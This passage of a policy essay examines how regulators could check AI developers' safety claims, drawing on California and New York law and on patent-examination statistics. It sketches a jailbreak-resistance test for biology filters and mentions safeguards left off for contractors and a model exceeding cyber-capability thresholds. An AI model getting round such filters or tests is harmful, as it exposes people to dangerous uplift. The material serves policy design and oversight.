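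By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, the company must also publish a transparency report. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The company may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

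A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they comply with their own frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

A developer can therefore make a false safety claim without breaking the law. If OpenAI had claimed, based only on Irregular's tests, that Astra could not break into hardened software, it would have been wrong but would probably have owed no penalty. Showing a violation would require evidence of what the developer knew or should have known, most of which the company holds. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the good-faith exception among the amendments that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

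The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* now caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to missing or defective documents, banned statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. For even the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the section provides no way to have a false statement corrected.

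New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is now very similar to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on changes that became law in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which made those changes, copies most of California's duties, along with its ban on false statements and its good-faith exception. A potentially important difference is that New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, while California requires only a description of how they approach it.

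| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration of developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |
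| Who can add filing requirements | Legislature | Department of Financial Services |

New York also lowered its penalties, which were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended law explicitly creates no private right to sue over violations.

### How far this amounts to registration

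*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes registration as a requirement that a person, property or product be known to a government agency before it can lawfully take part in the economy. In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of the most capable AI models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. They would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent entries but would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration.

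In California, developers publish their frameworks and reports on their own websites, and no official has to confirm that these are complete before a model goes on sale. Even under the 1793 patent law, someone checked an applicant's papers before a patent was issued.

New York comes closer. From 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls this a registration program. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a list of companies that have filed, and can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information. However, the register lists companies rather than models, and the statement doesn't have to include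 anything about safety. The office can also consider new reporting rules, including one requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

Critics object that the California law goes no further than disclosure. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law gets developers to disclose what they intend to do, whereas catastrophic risk calls for verifying that they comply. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement will have to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

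John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and others write in their Carnegie report that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but only if the filings contain usable evidence.

California is already considering going beyond disclosure. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. Hadfield was one of four expert advisers on the recommendations. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports a bill to tighten the rules. If the legislature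 agrees, California will have made this change much faster than Congress, which took 43 years to do the same for patents.

### What a complete filing can leave unsaid

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria to measure how much the companies commit to. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. A score of 0% meant that the framework did not mention the subject, and 100% meant that it met the highest standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

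Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. No company defined acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. Most defined dangerous abilities with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help to an attacker) without saying how much help would qualify. None gave a measurable standard for the safeguards on a released model, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate".

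The scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so promising a lot can get a careless company a good score, and a careful company will score badly if it publishes little. The researchers also gave credit for having a process without judging whether it was any good, and they deliberately chose a demanding benchmark. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped the company G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they scored.

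The same study found that a framework combining the best provision on each subject from any of the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. That gap is harder to attribute to a strict benchmark. Most companies could be much more specific on many subjects by copying what a competitor had already written, though on some subjects no company had written a useful provision.

None of this shows that a company broke SB 53, which does not require a high score. The law may discourage precision, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework but the law sets no minimum for how specific that framework must be. Wording such as "may consider" therefore carries less legal risk than a number. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in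 cybersecurity tests.

### A checklist for a safety filing

A regulator can make precision part of the formal check by examining whether the developer has stated each claim clearly enough for somebody to prove it false. It would not decide whether the claim is true. The law would also have to list the subjects on which developers must make a claim, or they could pass the check by claiming very little.

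| Item | What the developer states | The office returns the filing if |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, with its filters and connected tools | One name covers several versions |
| Exact claim | A single statement that is either true or false | Key words such as "robust" have no definition |
| Threshold | The number or event that separates success from failure | There is no dividing line |
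| Conditions of use | Who has access, through which products, with which safeguards on | A group of users is left out |
| Index of evidence | Every test or record relied on, with its date and holder | An item is missing, or redacted without a reason |
| Expiry | An end date, and any changes that end the claim sooner | The claim has no end date |
| Responsible officer | A named person who signs the claim and answers questions about it | Nobody has signed |
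| Refuting result | A result that would show the claim to be false | No possible result would count against it |

A developer might claim, in the kind of language developers use now, "Our safeguards make it extremely difficult to obtain meaningful uplift towards a biological weapon." As with Anthropic's claim about its cybersecurity safeguards, a single jailbreak would not refute this, and the developer could also reply that any help the model gave was not meaningful.

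Promising a jailbreak success rate below 1% would be better, but it leaves open who is attacking and for how long. Most attempts may fail until one person discovers a technique that works almost every time. A contestable version has to limit the attacker's effort as well:

> This claim covers version 4.1 of our model, as offered to all customers and contractors, with both biology filters on. Five testers, each with an ordinary account and two years' experience of attacking AI models, will have 40 hours each, and none will find a technique that obtains correct answers to 10 or more of the 50 questions in annex A. Two independent biologists will judge the results using the answers in that annex, and the claim is false if any tester succeeds. Annex B lists our own tests, with dates and the location of the records. The claim expires on 30 June 2027, or as soon as we change the model or either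 filter. Our head of safeguards has signed it and will answer questions about it.

The figures are illustrative, and the office would have to keep annex A confidential. But an official with no training in biology could confirm that every item is present, and a challenger would know what to test.

A "low" rating for catastrophic risk cannot be rewritten this way as a whole. But the office could require the developer to list the premises behind the rating, such as that the model cannot work unsupervised for more than a day, and to state what result would refute each one.

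The new wording is also a weaker claim than the original. A developer could choose 50 questions that its filters handle well and leave out those whose answers would help an attacker most. The filing would still pass a check for form, because judging whether the questions are the right ones requires a biologist.

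## Estimating how many false claims get through

A filing that passes a formal check may still contain a false claim, and the break-even rule depends on how often this happens. The rate of one filing in ten used in the worked example for AI was only an assumption. A regulator might try to measure the rate from the outcomes of challenges. But challengers do not choose claims at random, so if outsiders contest 50 claims and defeat 20, the share of all accepted claims that are false could be far higher or lower than 40%.

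### The selection effect

Suppose two regulators have each accepted 1,000 safety claims, and a tribunal that never makes mistakes rules on every challenge. The numbers are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False claims among them | 50 | 400 |
| Claims that outsiders contest | 50 | 50 |
| Contested claims that turn out false | 20 | 20 |
| Failure rate among contested claims | 40% | 40% |
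| True error rate | 5% | 40% |
| False claims that nobody corrects | 30 | 380 |

Both regulators see 50 challenges and 20 defeats, yet false claims are eight times as common in system B. Challengers in system A correct 40% of the false claims, and those in system B correct 5%. This is the selection effect, the bias that arises because contested claims are not a random sample of all claims. It follows a simple formula:

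e/(1 − e) = f/(1 − f) × b/a

Here *e* is the share of all accepted claims that are false, and *f* is the share of contested claims that are false. The chance that somebody contests a false claim is *a*, and the chance that somebody contests a true one is *b*. In system B, *a* and *b* are both 5%, so *f* equals *e*. In system A, *a* is 40% and *b* is about 3%, so *f* is much larger than *e*.

The results of challenges reveal f, but not a or b. Without an assumption about a and b, the table shows only that between 2% and 97% of accepted claims are false. The share is 2% if only the 20 claims that challengers defeated are false, and 97% if every claim is false except the 30 that survived a challenge.

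With patents, it is not even clear whether f is too high or too low. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), the US Patent Office thinks that companies accused of infringement often pay for a licence when the patent is strong and go to court when it is weak. That would make f too high. In Chiou's bargaining model, owners of weak patents are the ones who settle, which would make f too low.

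George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 theory suggests that f may have little to do with e. Two sides who agree about who will win have good reason to settle, so the cases that reach a ruling are mostly close ones, whatever the other patents are like. IPWatchdog's *Fallacy Dispelled* (2025) uses this theory to argue that we can learn nothing from court rulings about the quality of patents in general. That goes too far, because somebody who knew how cases were selected could correct for it, although they would need information from outside the court records.

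Challenges to AI developers' claims would also have a selection effect. Outsiders can test safeguards more easily than compliance, so they would challenge claims about safeguards more often, even if claims about compliance were more often false.

### Extrapolating from court rulings

Allison, Lemley and Schwartz (2015), in *Our Divided Patent System*, studied every patent suit filed in US federal district courts in 2008 and 2009. Lemley and Schwartz, both experienced patent litigators, read the court files themselves. The data include 441 final rulings on validity, with each patent in each case counted separately. Courts held the patent invalid in 188 of these rulings (42.6%). The rate was 25.6% for chemistry and 52.2% for mechanical inventions. It was 80% for biotechnology, but that is based on only 15 rulings, and seven of the 12 that held a patent invalid came from a single Supreme Court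 case.

These figures have no sampling error, because they cover every final ruling in those suits. But most suits settle before a court rules on the merits, and Allison and colleagues could not tell which way this biases the result. For litigated patents as a whole, 42.6% is too high if the patents in settled suits are mostly strong, and too low if they are mostly weak ones, whose owners settled for less than a defence would have cost.

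Court procedure probably pushes the figure up. A defendant can ask the judge to invalidate a patent without a trial. Granting the request is a final ruling, but refusing it leaves the question open, and the patent drops out of the count if the parties then settle. Judges refused 295 of 426 such requests, so the count may miss many patents that had survived a challenge.

Courts also make mistakes. Marco (2005) used share price movements after patent rulings to estimate how often investors believed courts erred. Investors behaved as if courts struck down 45% of valid patents and almost never upheld invalid ones. If those beliefs were correct, courts would invalidate 45% of litigated patents even if all of them were valid, slightly more than the share Allison and colleagues observed. Investors' beliefs are weak evidence of courts' true error rates, but a regulator still should not assume that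 every claim that fails a challenge is false.

Henkel and Zischka (2015), in *Why most patents are invalid*, tried to generalise from court rulings to patents that nobody had contested. They studied Germany, where challengers contest a patent's validity in a nullity suit, separate from any infringement suit. From 2010 to 2012 the Federal Patent Court found 45% of the patents it ruled on fully invalid and another 33% partly invalid. To learn how these patents differed from the rest, Henkel and Zischka interviewed 15 patent attorneys, lawyers and judges, surveyed 320 attorneys and lawyers, and analysed all the court's nullity rulings from those years.

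An earlier version of *How many patents are truly valid?* (2019) forecast that the court would find 47% of randomly chosen patents fully invalid and 82% at least partly invalid. Both figures are slightly higher than those for patents that challengers had contested. The journal version more cautiously puts a random patent's chance of being found invalid "in the same range" as a contested one's.

The reasoning behind the forecast is plausible. When patents failed, it was mostly because the challenger had found prior art that the examiner had missed, and a challenger can spend far more on searching than an examiner can. Larger challengers were also more likely to get a patent declared fully invalid. If patents fail because somebody searched hard for evidence against them, many uncontested patents would also fail after an equally thorough search.

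But no court tried a random sample of patents. The lawyers forecast from their experience with disputes, and the statistical analysis extrapolated from contested patents to uncontested ones. The 82% figure also depends on a challenger being willing to pay for a thorough search against every patent, including worthless ones.

Another German lawyer, Aloys Hüttermann, reached a very different conclusion about litigated patents by making an assumption about those the court never considered. *Are most patents in Germany valid after all?* (2016), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, summarises his argument. Only about half of the companies sued for infringement in Germany respond with a nullity suit. Hüttermann assumed that the other half accept that the patent is probably valid. Counting their cases raises the share of litigated patents that survive from about 20% to about 60%. Hüttermann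 admits that the number of cases he added is somewhat arbitrary. According to the post, a defendant may also think a patent is invalid but expect to win more easily by denying infringement.

### Evidence from hurried examiners and from a model

Another approach is to compare examiners' decisions on all applications, including those that never lead to a dispute. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, did this with about 1.16 million applications that American examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Like their later cost comparison, the study relied on promotions that give the same examiner less time per application.

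Patent examiners' grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at the highest grade studied than at the lowest. Controlling for years of experience reduced the difference to 10.3 points. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and then tended to fall the longer examiners stayed at that grade. If examiners were growing lax with age, the rates should have kept rising. Rejections for obviousness, which take the most work, also became a smaller share of all rejections after promotion.

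Senior examiners also have less supervision, which might explain some of the increase. But grant rates rose after the early promotions too, when the formal rules on supervision did not change.

Frakes and Wasserman calculated that giving all examiners as much time as those at the lowest grade would reduce the overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points, from 68% to about 54%. On that estimate, roughly one in five granted patents was granted because the examiner was short of time.

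This error rate is incomplete because it leaves out the mistakes examiners make even when they have plenty of time. It also assumes that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average. The lower success rate at the European and Japanese offices does not prove that each extra patent is invalid, since an application can fail abroad for other reasons.

*Patent Screening, Innovation, and Welfare* (Schankerman and Schuett, 2020) infers the number of undeserved patents from an economic model. In the model, a patent is undeserved if the invention would have been developed without one, which only the inventor knows. The patent office rejects some of the undeserving applications. An inventor who gets a patent offers a licence to a competitor, who either accepts it or goes to court, and the court is assumed always to rule correctly.

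Schankerman and Schuett chose the model's unknown values so that its predictions matched American data on patent grants, lawsuits, court rulings, research spending and productivity. In the best match, 60% of applications were undeserving and the patent office caught 48% of those. On those figures, about 31 undeserving and 40 deserving applications out of every 100 become patents, so 44% of patents are undeserving.

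Only about 6% of these undeserving patents would be exposed to a court challenge. Just 17% are valuable enough to be worth a lawsuit, and the owners of about two-thirds of those avoid one by offering the competitor a cheap licence. Amazon's patent on one-click shopping, which many people thought invalid, ran its full term without a final court ruling because Amazon settled its lawsuit by licensing the patent to Barnes & Noble.

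In the same model, registering patents without examining them was worse for society than having no patents at all, even with perfect courts. The size of that loss depends on how monopolies affect prices, so it does not carry over to AI. Challenges fail to prevent the loss because challengers ignore false claims that are not worth the cost of a dispute, and the same may be true of AI developers' safety claims.

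The model's weakest assumption is that courts strike down exactly those patents that the inventor did not need. Real courts instead decide whether an invention was new and not obvious. If their rulings do not correspond to the model's distinction, fitting the model to those rulings gives a wrong estimate of the share of undeserving patents.

### Auditing patents at random

A patent office can also estimate its error rate by checking randomly chosen files. At the European Patent Office (EPO), a unit independent of the examining departments does this with applications that examiners are about to grant. In 2025 it found at least one fault affecting validity in 11.2% of the files it audited, down from 15.4% in 2022. In 6.6% of files, examiners had wrongly assessed whether the invention was new or inventive, and in 4.6% they had let the applicant add something not in the original application.

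The office chooses samples large enough to keep the margin of error within 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The true rate for 2025 was therefore probably between 9% and 14%. Because auditors see the files before the office issues the patents, it can correct any faults they find. But it cannot correct faults in files it did not sample, so it presumably issued about one in nine of the unaudited patents with a fault.

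The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) also audits a random sample of its examiners' work every year, according to its *Quality metrics*. It reports separately on four legal requirements, and in 2023 between 92% and 98% of patents met each one. GAO notes that only 84% met all four and the office has no target for this combined figure.

Supervisors at the American office separately review work to rate individual examiners, and GAO found that these reviews probably overstate quality. The supervisors don't have to select work at random, and they can leave out some of the errors they find. An examiner can pass even if every piece of reviewed work contains an error.

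Random selection solves the problem of which patents to check, but auditors can still miss errors. The EPO's 11% is far below the 82% that Henkel and Zischka forecast for German courts. One likely reason is that a company with a lot of money at stake will search longer for contrary evidence than an auditor will.

### What counts as an error

The estimates also differ because they count different things. For example, the University of Akron's *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* describes research estimating that about 7% of the numbered claims in granted American patents do not meet the threshold for patentability. Nearly one patent in five contains at least one such claim.

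| Source | What counts as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University of Akron | A granted claim below the patentability threshold | 7% of claims |
| EPO | A fault affecting validity that an auditor finds | 11% of audited files |
| GAO | Failure to meet at least one of four legal requirements | 16% of patents |
| Frakes and Wasserman | A grant that an examiner with more time would have refused | About 20% of patents |
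| Allison and colleagues | A final court ruling of invalidity | 43% of patents with a final ruling on validity |
| Schankerman and Schuett | A patent the inventor did not need | 44% of patents |
| Henkel and Zischka | A forecast that a court would find the patent at least partly invalid | 82% of patents |

Whether an estimate counts false claims or documents containing them would matter for AI as well. If 2% of safety claims were false and errors were independent, a filing with 20 claims would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one false claim.

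The estimate also depends on the standard used. Mark Schankerman co-wrote both the study that considers 44% of American patents undeserving and *Screening Property Rights for Innovation* (Matcham and Schankerman, 2023), which calls examination "moderately effective, given the existing standards for patentability". These conclusions are compatible, because a patent can meet the legal standard even if the inventor would have developed the invention without it.

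USPTO auditors apply a more lenient standard, asking whether the examiner's decision was reasonable rather than whether they would have made the same one. The law can also change after an examiner has applied it correctly. In the Supreme Court case that accounts for seven of the biotechnology rulings, a lower court had upheld some of the patents.

Auditors of AI developers would face a similar choice of standards. A developer whose careful tests missed a dangerous ability would probably owe no penalty under California's good-faith exception, but anyone who relied on its claim would still have been exposed to the danger. The e in the break-even rule has to include such claims, because the harm does not depend on whether the developer was at fault. Auditors should therefore record whether a claim was false separately from whether the developer had reason to know it was.

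Some claims are only partly wrong. A patent owner can often save a patent by narrowing it, and German courts count the result as partial invalidity. The failure rate in the German rulings is 45% if only full invalidity counts, and 78% if partial invalidity counts too. Henkel and Zischka treated half of the partial rulings as defeats for the owner, which their interviewees thought reasonable, and arrived at 62%. *Are most patents in Germany valid after all?* objects to counting every partial ruling as a defeat, because the change is often too small to stop the owner from enforcing the patent.

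Narrowing a patent claim is still evidence of an error, since the office had granted more than the applicant deserved. How serious the error was depends on what the owner had to give up. If a developer claims that a biology filter covers all traffic, but the filter was off for contractors, the developer could correct the claim by limiting it to customers. That correction could be small or very large, depending on who the contractors were and what they could do with the model. An audit should record both that the claim changed and what the developer had to remove from it.

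### What is known for AI

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for AI safety claims. There are known failures, but no count of all the claims developers made over the same period, which a rate would require. Scores for safety frameworks, such as those from Stelling and colleagues, measure what developers promise rather than whether their claims are true.

Known failures are also a biased sample of all failures. Anthropic disclosed that its filters had been off for contractors, which is how the public learned of it. A developer that never looked for such a lapse, or kept quiet about one, would appear to have a better record. Regulators who compared developers by their known failures would penalise the ones that report honestly.

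### A random audit of safety claims

A regulator could measure the error rate directly by choosing accepted claims at random and examining them thoroughly. It would need a list of every claim, which it could compile from filings that follow the earlier checklist. The regulator should draw the sample after the filings are in, so that developers cannot take extra care over the claims that auditors will check. It should also decide in advance what counts as an error. Auditors would need enough access to internal records to judge each claim, and would report any claims they could not resolve instead of counting them as true.

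The number of claims to audit depends on the precision the regulator wants. For a very large number of accepted claims, the usual formula at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

where p is the expected error rate and m is the margin of error. When there are only N claims in total, the regulator can divide n by 1 + (n − 1)/N. The table assumes an error rate of 10%. Its last column supposes that developers submit 30 filings a year with 20 claims each.

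| Margin of error | Sample from a very large number of claims | Sample from 600 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 139 | 113 |
| 3 percentage points | 385 | 235 |
| 2.5 percentage points, as at the EPO | 554 | 289 |

If examining a filing costs $5 million, as in the earlier example, and the cost divides evenly among its 20 claims, auditing 113 claims would cost about $28 million, compared with $150 million for examining all 30 filings.

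The audit will underestimate the rate of false claims if auditors miss some. To estimate how many they miss, the regulator could have two teams check the same sample without seeing each other's results. Suppose one team finds eight false claims and the other finds six, with four appearing on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's eight, which suggests that it catches about half of all false claims. Its six findings therefore suggest a total of about 12, although the teams found only ten between them. This method works only if the teams miss different things. If neither can detect that a filter was off, the estimate will still be too low. The regulator could also give some randomly chosen audits twice as much time, a test similar to Frakes and Wasserman's study. If the longer audits found more false claims, the shorter ones must have missed some.

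With an audited value for e, the regulator could also learn how well challengers choose their targets. If 10% of all claims are false but 40% of contested claims are, then by the selection formula, challengers are six times as likely to contest a false claim as a true one. The regulator could then calculate q, the chance that a challenger corrects a false claim. If 60 of the 600 claims were false and challengers had defeated 12 of them, q would be 20%, well below the 50% assumed in the earlier example.

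The overall rate could be misleading if developers padded their filings with easy claims. Ten false claims about minor matters may also do less harm than one about whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. The regulator could avoid both problems by auditing every claim about the gravest dangers and a sample of the rest, then reporting the two rates separately.

Only a few developers make these claims, and each developer's claims tend to be right or wrong together because the same people produce them using the same tests. A regulator can still estimate how many of this year's claims are false if it samples from every developer, but that estimate is a poor guide to next year's claims or to those of a new company.

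Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of claims sampled from each developer and ρ measures how similar one developer's claims are to each other. Suppose auditors check 19 claims from each of six developers, and ρ is 0.2. The 114 claims carry as much information as 25 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 percentage points to about 12. Checking more claims from the same six developers hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would carry only as much information as 30 independent ones.

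Comparing the developers would be just as difficult. If auditors found two false claims among one company's 19, its underlying error rate could be from about 1% to 33%. Combining three years of audits would narrow that range, but by the third year the company would have replaced its models and probably many of its tests.

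## Getting challengers to come forward

A random audit corrects only the false claims in its sample. A regulator depends on outsiders to challenge the rest, and they will do so only if they have the motive and the money. European patents provide a long record of how often outsiders come forward.

### How often anyone opposes a European patent

Mulder reports in *Improved opposition statistics in the EPO annual reports* that opponents contested about 4% of European patents between 2008 and 2016. The share had fallen to 2.1% by 2024, according to the EPO's *Statistics 2024* (2025), and it was the same in 2025.

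The opposition rate fell because the office now grants far more patents, not because opponents file fewer oppositions. Opponents filed about 2,900 oppositions a year in the earlier period, and 3,056 against the patents whose nine-month opposition window closed in 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of patents open to opposition rose by 47%, while the number opposed rose by between a quarter and a third.

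| Field, 2024 | Patents open to opposition | Patents opposed | Rate | Oppositions per opposed patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chemistry | 568 | 50 | 8.8% | 1.38 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 1,734 | 90 | 5.2% | 2.49 |
| Medical technology | 5,160 | 107 | 2.1% | 1.19 |
| Computer technology | 4,459 | 14 | 0.3% | 1.00 |
| All fields | 113,698 | 2,385 | 2.1% | 1.28 |

The figures for 2025, which use broader groups, range from 8.5% in agriculture and food to 0.5% in digital technology. Patents on valuable drugs attract many opponents. According to Mewburn Ellis, a law firm that acts in many of these cases, patents on Novartis's heart drug Entresto and Boehringer Ingelheim's diabetes drug Jardiance drew the most oppositions in 2025, and the same two companies led the list in 2024.

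In 2024 the EPO's panels revoked 27% of the contested patents they ruled on, upheld 44% in amended form and rejected the opposition in the other 29%. The office describes the outcomes as consistent up to 2025. Opponents therefore get at least part of what they want in about seven cases out of ten, but because they choose which patents to contest, this rate is weak evidence about the patents they leave alone. A standard case took 19.1 months on average in 2025, and one side or the other appeals roughly half of the decisions.

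### Two readings of a low rate

If Lemley is right that most patents do not matter, a rate of 2% is no cause for concern.

There is good evidence that more valuable patents are more likely to be challenged. *Determinants of Opposition Against EPO Patent Grants* (Harhoff and Reitzig, 2002) studied 13,389 biotechnology and drug patents from applications filed between 1978 and 1996. Opponents contested 8.6% of them. As a rough measure of a patent's value, the paper counted how often later patents cited it within four years of its filing. Opponents contested 6.6% of the patents with no citations, 16% of those with four to six, and 44.6% of those with more than nine. The last group contained only 83 patents, but the pattern held after adjusting for technical field, the owner's nationality and other differences.

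Even so, more than half of the most cited patents went unopposed. Opposition was also less likely when the owner held more patents. For an owner with an average portfolio of about 27, having another 100 reduced the chance of opposition by 2.7 percentage points. Harhoff and Reitzig suggest that owners with large portfolios can offer a challenger a licence in exchange for not opposing the patent, or retaliate with other patents they own.

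The other reading is that there are too few challenges. If opponents contest 2.1% of patents, and panels revoke or amend 71% of those, opposition corrects about 1.5% of all patents. Yet the EPO's own auditors found a fault affecting validity in 12.7% of the files they checked in 2024. Even if every correction dealt with one of those faults, about seven in eight faulty patents would remain uncorrected. Many of them may never affect anyone, but these figures don't show how many do.

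High costs are not the main reason for the low rate of opposition to patents. *Conflict Resolution, Public Goods and Patent Thickets* (Harhoff, von Graevenitz and Wagner, 2013) puts the average cost of an opposition at between €6,000 and €50,000, including lawyers. That is small compared with the cost of an American patent lawsuit or the profit from a successful product. A regulator should not assume that people will challenge AI developers' safety claims just because the procedure is cheap.

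### Why one challenger pays for everyone

Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges explained part of the problem in a 2004 article for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Symposium on Implementing Reform of the Patent System*. A company that defeats a patent pays the whole cost, but its rivals share the benefit. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each company would rather let another bring the challenge.

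Suppose five firms each expect to pay $2 million in royalties before a patent expires. A challenge would cost $1.5 million and have an even chance of success. A firm acting alone would spend $1.5 million for an expected saving of $1 million, so it does better to pay the royalties.

If it did challenge and win, the other four firms would save $8 million without spending anything. *Patent Law as Public Law* explains that, under the Supreme Court's 1971 Blonder-Tongue decision, an owner can never again enforce a patent that a court has found invalid, even against companies that took no part in the case. For the five firms together, the challenge is worth $5 million and costs $1.5 million. But each firm waits for another to go first, so the patent remains in force.

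The owner also has more at stake than any challenger. It would lose all $10 million, five times what one firm would save. Suppose either side could shift the odds by 15 percentage points by spending another $1 million on lawyers and experts. That shift is worth $1.5 million to the owner but only $300,000 to a lone challenger, so only the owner spends the money, and the challenger's chance of success drops from 50% to 35%. Farrell and Merges, quoted in the blog post *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004), concluded that litigation is "an inadequate substitute for adequate patent examination".

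Even the firms' combined saving may be too small to justify a challenge. When a whole industry pays the same royalty, companies can pass most of it on to customers. If the five firms pass on four-fifths, each would keep only $400,000 of the saving from a successful challenge. An even chance of that is worth $200,000, less than each firm's equal share of the cost, $300,000, so they would still refuse. Customers as a group have the most to gain, but there are many of them and each loses very little.

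Some companies fight anyway. A firm called Soverain claimed that its patents covered the online shopping cart, and had cases pending against more than 30 companies. Victoria's Secret and Avon had fought Soverain and lost. The retailer Newegg, which had a policy of never settling such cases, lost at trial but won on appeal in 2013, which spared the other companies the expense of fighting. *Why Newegg is Exceptional (And Just Saved You Money!)* (2013), on the technology industry association blog Patent Progress, observes that settling early would have been easier and probably cheaper, and that patent owners often punish companies that fight by offering them worse terms later.

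Harhoff and colleagues tested the free-rider argument on about a million European patents. For each field, they measured how concentrated the patents held by the patent owner's rivals were among a few companies, reasoning that a rival with a larger share of the field would keep more of the benefit of a successful opposition. Where concentration was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, the chance of opposition was 0.75 percentage points higher, compared with an average of about 6%.

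The result supports Farrell and Merges, but not strongly. Concentration of patents is an indirect measure of who gains from an opposition. In a simple comparison, the more concentrated fields had fewer oppositions. The expected increase appeared only after Harhoff and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between fields and for the characteristics of each patent.

### Settlements that end the challenge

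A patent owner can also pay a challenger to give up. Suppose a drug earns its maker $100 million a year. If a company that sells cheap generic copies defeats the patent, the maker's profit falls to $40 million and the generic company earns $20 million. Patients save the other $40 million through lower prices. The maker could instead pay the generic company $30 million a year to drop the case and stay out of the market. Both companies would be better off, and patients would keep paying the old price.

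In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that these "pay-for-delay" deals can sometimes harm competition enough to break antitrust law. It did not ban them outright, so courts have to weigh each deal separately.

Under American law, the first generic company to successfully challenge a drug patent also gets 180 days in which other generic companies must stay out of the market. This is a strong incentive to go first. But later challengers can't earn the reward, so a patent owner that pays the first challenger to drop its case has removed the one with the most to gain.

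European opponents can settle too, and Mulder notes that some withdraw after agreeing a licence. But the EPO may continue a case after the opponent withdraws. An owner who pays an opponent to withdraw therefore cannot be sure of saving the patent, which makes the deal less attractive.

An AI developer might buy silence more cheaply than a drug company, because many challengers have no sales to give up. It could hire a researcher who has broken its safeguards, or pay a bug bounty (a reward for reporting a flaw privately) on condition that the researcher tells nobody else. The developer may well fix the flaw, but the people relying on its claim would never learn that it had been false. A tribunal for AI claims should therefore have the EPO's power to finish a case without the challenger. The regulator could also require developers to report any payment to a person who had evidence against a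 claim.

### Paying people to challenge

Several remedies would make a firm in the royalty example more willing to bring a challenge. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which a challenge would pay for itself, assuming the firm keeps its whole $2 million saving and that the owner also spends $1.5 million on the case.

| Arrangement | Lowest chance of success worth pursuing |
|---|---|
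| One firm pays its own costs | 75% |
| The loser pays both sides' costs | 60% |
| The other four firms repay their share if the challenger wins | 47% |
| The owner repays the challenger's costs if the challenger wins | 43% |
| A successful challenger receives a $3 million bounty | 30% |
| All five firms share the cost from the start | 15% |

If a challenger has a 50% chance of winning, making the loser pay both sides' costs is not enough to encourage a challenge. The challenger would recover its costs if it won but pay twice as much if it lost. A costs award available only to the challenger works better, but it also fails when the chance of winning is 35%.

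Parchomovsky and Stein (2016) favour the arrangement in the table's third row. When a defendant wins with an argument that also protects others, those others would have to pay a fair share of the winner's legal costs. This addresses free riding directly, but the effect is modest because a challenger that fails still bears the whole loss.
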